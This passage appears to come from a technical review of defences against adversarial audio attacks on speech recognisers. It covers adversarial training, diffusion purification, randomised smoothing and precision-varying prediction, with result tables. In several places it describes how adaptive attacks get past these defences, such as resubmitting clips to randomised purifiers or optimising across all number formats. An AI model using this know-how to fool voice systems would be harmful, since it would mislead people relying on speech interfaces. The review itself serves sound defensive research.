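The neural codecs' excellent results are suspect, because an attacker with more knowledge and five times the amplitude should not do less damage. Prescott and colleagues checked the optimisation and found that the attack had made little progress towards its own goal. They then replaced each hard choice of a codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries when computing the gradient, much as AudioHijack does for discrete audio tokens. The new attack raised the WER substantially for codecs with few or a moderate number of stages, and removed most of the apparent advantage of a moderate number. This is still not a worst case, because they sharpened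 the averages on one fixed schedule instead of tuning it to each codec.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about images. Their strong adaptive attacks on several compression models broke those whose output looked unrealistic, but models that produced realistic, faithful images were much harder to attack. They argue that realistic reconstructions are inherently more robust because they stay close to natural images, and that the result was not due to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

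Both conclusions could be right, since the two groups studied different media and codecs. But the speech results show that a codec can easily seem robust until somebody finds a better gradient, so the realism explanation needs to hold up against further attacks before a defender relies on it. Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and neural codecs may protect better against targeted ones, which are harder to carry out.

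## Robust training, purification and guaranteed robustness

A detector can reject a suspicious recording, but it doesn't recover the right transcript. Other defences try to recognise what the speaker said despite the perturbation. Developers can train the model on adversarial examples, clean the recording with a generative model, or add random noise to many copies of the recording and combine the model's outputs. These methods have worked much better on single words than on sentences.

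### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its loss on recordings. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could make within a limit ε:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where y is the correct transcript and E is the average over the training data. In practice, the program attacks the current model, updates the weights using the resulting examples, and then attacks the new model.

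Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Stronger attacks are impractical for large datasets. At about six minutes per clip, Carlini and Wagner's attack would take more than a year to process 100,000 clips on one graphics card. Developers therefore train on weak attacks with few steps.

Sentences make the task harder as well as slower. Whisper chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and an attacker can disrupt any of these choices. Nafez and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TransferBreaker, their defence for privately fine-tuned recognisers. These are the average WERs, with attacks made on the public model at 27 dB or more:

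| Fine-tuning | Clean speech | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

In a test that was not white-box, standard adversarial training more than halved the errors under attack but raised the error rate on clean speech by about four points. When the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence, TransferBreaker's WER for Polish and Portuguese was between 37% and 49% on three of the models, compared with 17% to 33% under the simpler attack.

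Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training. For example, it did little against the feature-based attack by Liao and colleagues.

### Removing the perturbation with a diffusion model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced AudioPure, which cleans the recording before it reaches an existing classifier. AudioPure first adds noise:

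x_n = √a_n · x + √(1 − a_n) · z.

Here x is the incoming recording, z is random noise, and a_n is the share of the recording's power that remains after n steps. A diffusion model trained on clean speech then removes the noise one step at a time. The model's full process has 200 steps, but AudioPure normally uses only three.

After three steps, a_n is 0.9994, so the added noise has a typical amplitude of √0.0006, or about 0.024, on a scale where samples lie between −1 and 1. In the main test, the attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002, about a twelfth of the noise's typical amplitude. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model has learned to restore speech but not perturbations. The noise also has about half the amplitude of a quiet clip whose typical amplitude is 0.05.

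The test used recordings of the ten spoken digits. The attacker knew the weights of both the purifier and the classifier and computed the gradient through every purification step. The table gives the share of clips classified correctly. In the "total energy" column, the limit applies to the perturbation's overall size instead of the change to each sample.

| Defence | Clean | 10 attack steps | 100 attack steps | 100 steps, total energy | FakeBob |
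|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure did best against the white-box attacks. The attack stopped improving after about 70 steps, and averaging its gradient over several random draws barely helped, so the result doesn't seem to be due to a weak attack. The paper also presents AudioPure as better against black-box attacks, but adversarial training did better in the paper's own FakeBob results.

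For a clip with a typical amplitude of 0.05, changing each sample by 0.002 gives an SNR of about 28 dB. Louder attacks needed more purification steps. With five steps, accuracy was 82% when samples could change by up to 0.01, 42% at 0.03 and zero at 0.05. But more steps also remove more of the speech, and with ten steps, accuracy under the weakest attack was only 67%.

AudioPure's results were less impressive on a second dataset, where it had only four keywords to choose from. It classified 91% of clean clips correctly and 61% after a ten-step attack. Three purification steps raised the processing time for a one-second clip from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds on a fast graphics card.

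Because AudioPure's noise is random, an attacker can resubmit a clip that failed and may succeed on a later try. If a clip fooled the system on 16% of independent tries, it would succeed at least once in ten tries 83% of the time. In *DiffHammer*, Wang et al. (2024) built a general attack on diffusion purifiers that accounts for this risk and concentrates on the purifications most likely to fail. The attack was effective within 10 to 30 rounds, and they question whether diffusion purification is reliable at all. AudioPure's 84% may therefore overstate its robustness.

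### Purifying whole sentences

*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of AudioPure to DeepSpeech. It used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 900 Common Voice recordings, each one to seven seconds long. The attack succeeds if DeepSpeech outputs exactly the attacker's sentence. The last three columns give character accuracy, which is one minus the character error rate measured against what the speaker said.

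| Length | Attack success, no purifier | Attack success, two steps | Clean, no purifier | Clean, two steps | Attacked, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 s | 71.3% | 0% | 78.0% | 65.3% | 45.8% |
| 3–4 s | 90.7% | 0% | 86.0% | 67.3% | 39.7% |
| 6–7 s | 94.3% | 0% | 86.1% | 64.8% | 40.1% |

The attacker's sentence disappeared every time, and Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defence. But more than half of the characters were still wrong, so a user would rarely have got the intended command. The purifier also badly damaged clean speech, perhaps partly because it was the same ready-made diffusion model that AudioPure had used on spoken digits. They did not test an adaptive attack, and even faint noise is known to destroy ordinary adversarial examples of this kind.

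Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *WavePurifier*, a diffusion-based purifier for longer commands. It cuts the spectrogram into chunks, purifies different frequency bands by different amounts, and then removes leftover noise. They tested it on examples from three attacks, using two recognisers and four commercial services, and reported lower error rates than with seven earlier defences. In their threat model, the attacker has limited computation for each example. This favours the defence, because adaptive attacks on diffusion models need a lot of computation.

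They also argue that adding noise brings an adversarial recording closer to the original. If both receive the same noise, the difference between them shrinks from δ to √a_n · δ. This shrinkage is significant after many steps, but after AudioPure's three steps the factor is still 0.9997. With so few steps, the defense must work almost entirely by drowning out the perturbation, as Bai and colleagues found for speaker verification.

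Purifiers don't transfer easily between tasks. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that a recogniser needs only intelligible speech, while a deepfake detector relies on subtle traces of synthesis that purification could erase. It proposes adjusting the strength of purification for each recording according to the detector's response.

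### A vote that comes with a guarantee

The tests above show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the output label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often.

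Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, which must be above one half. No perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. R is called the certified radius.

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case for the defender, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. If 90% of the cloud lies on the majority side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The attacker has to move the cloud at least that far to change the majority.

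With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.0256. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so a perturbation of this size, spread evenly, changes each sample by only 0.0002. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, its norm is 0.05 · √16,000 = 6.3, and the SNR at the edge of the guarantee is

20 · log₁₀(6.3 / 0.0256) ≈ 48 dB.

The defender's noise is at 8 dB, so it has about 10,000 times the power of the largest perturbation it provably stops. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same label, the guarantee would reach only about 38 dB at 99.9% confidence. For longer clips, the guarantee is weaker relative to the speech. Ten seconds of speech has ten times the energy, but R stays the same, so 48 dB becomes 58 dB. Successful targeted attacks on undefended Transformers and wav2vec 2.0 had SNRs of 32 to 40 dB, outside the guarantee in this example.

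More noise gives a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Wu and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.5 to spoken digits and used a diffusion model to remove it before classification. The system classified 45% of clips correctly without any perturbation, and 40% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.25. This radius is almost exactly the total-energy limit in their adaptive test, where AudioPure used much less noise and classified 84% of clips correctly under attack, more than twice the certified share.

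A certificate also applies only to added perturbations measured by this norm. It doesn't cover attacks that add echoes or rebuild the speech with a vocoder, unless the resulting change to the waveform is tiny.

### Voting on sentences

Majority voting works when many noisy copies of an input give the same output, but noisy copies of a spoken sentence rarely give the same transcript. Olivier and Raj (2021) found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that 100 copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore voted on individual words using ROVER, an older method for combining the outputs of several recognisers. ROVER aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. Given "turn in the light", "turn on a light" and "burn on the light", it would produce the correct sentence, "turn on the light", even though each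 transcript contains an error.

Olivier and Raj used 16 copies, which a graphics card can usually process together, because the vote itself slows down quickly as copies are added. They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech so that it could cope with the noise. The table gives its WER on 100 recordings under an untargeted attack that knew about the defence and averaged its gradient over 16 random draws:

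| SNR of the attack | Undefended | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| 35 dB | 63% | 31% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 43% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The defence roughly halved the errors at 30 and 35 dB but had almost no effect at 15 dB. Most of the protection came from the noise and the fine-tuning. With σ = 0.02, the vote lowered the WER on clean speech from 19% to 14%, but at 30 dB the WER was 46% with or without it.

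Targeted attacks still succeeded but needed much louder perturbations. The average SNR fell from 27 dB without a defence to 14 dB with σ = 0.01 and 8 dB with σ = 0.02. At 8 dB, the perturbation has nearly 80 times the power it had without a defence, and listeners would easily hear it. Olivier and Raj say their strongest defence resists all attacks with inaudible noise. This claim is reasonable for targeted attacks but overstated for untargeted ones, because a 30 dB perturbation can be hard to hear and still caused errors in more than 40% of the words.

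They also adapted the guarantee to sentences by turning transcription into a yes-or-no question: does the transcript of a noisy copy have a WER below a tolerance k against a reference sentence s? If the answer is yes with probability p, it remains yes more than half the time for any perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With k = 20%, a ten-word transcript could still have one wrong word, and an error involving a word like "not" could reverse the meaning. The theorem also does not show that s is what the speaker said.

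Certifying even one sentence would take tens of thousands of runs of the recogniser, which Olivier and Raj found infeasible. Their results with 16 copies are therefore measured but not certified.

### Changing the precision of the arithmetic

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with almost no overhead. For each recording, PVP runs the same network in a number format picked at random from three options: 32-bit and two common 16-bit formats. The formats round differently, so an adversarial example built for one may fail in another.

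Accuracy on clean audio hardly changed in most cases. Whisper's WER on clean audiobooks stayed at about 2.0%, although one recurrent model's rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. When attackers built examples for the 32-bit model, random precision kept Whisper from outputting the exact target sentence 44% of the time, and a wav2vec 2.0 model 39% of the time. The attack still worked more than half the time, partly because PVP picks the format the attacker used a third of the time. Pizarro and colleagues compare transcripts with the attacker's sentence, not with the original speech, so a failed attack does not mean the transcript was correct.

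An attacker who knew about PVP and optimised for all three formats at once succeeded every time. On wav2vec 2.0 models for German, this made the perturbations only about 1 to 2 dB louder.

PVP can also detect attacks by comparing the three transcripts, which took 0.08 seconds per recording. Combining it with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty in each format forced the adaptive attacker to use far more noise, with SNRs between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, averaged over short segments. At that level the perturbation is about as strong as the speech. The combined detector did no better than guessing against this attack, so the protection depends on someone hearing the noise. The adaptive attack ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary one, and a longer run might find a quieter perturbation.
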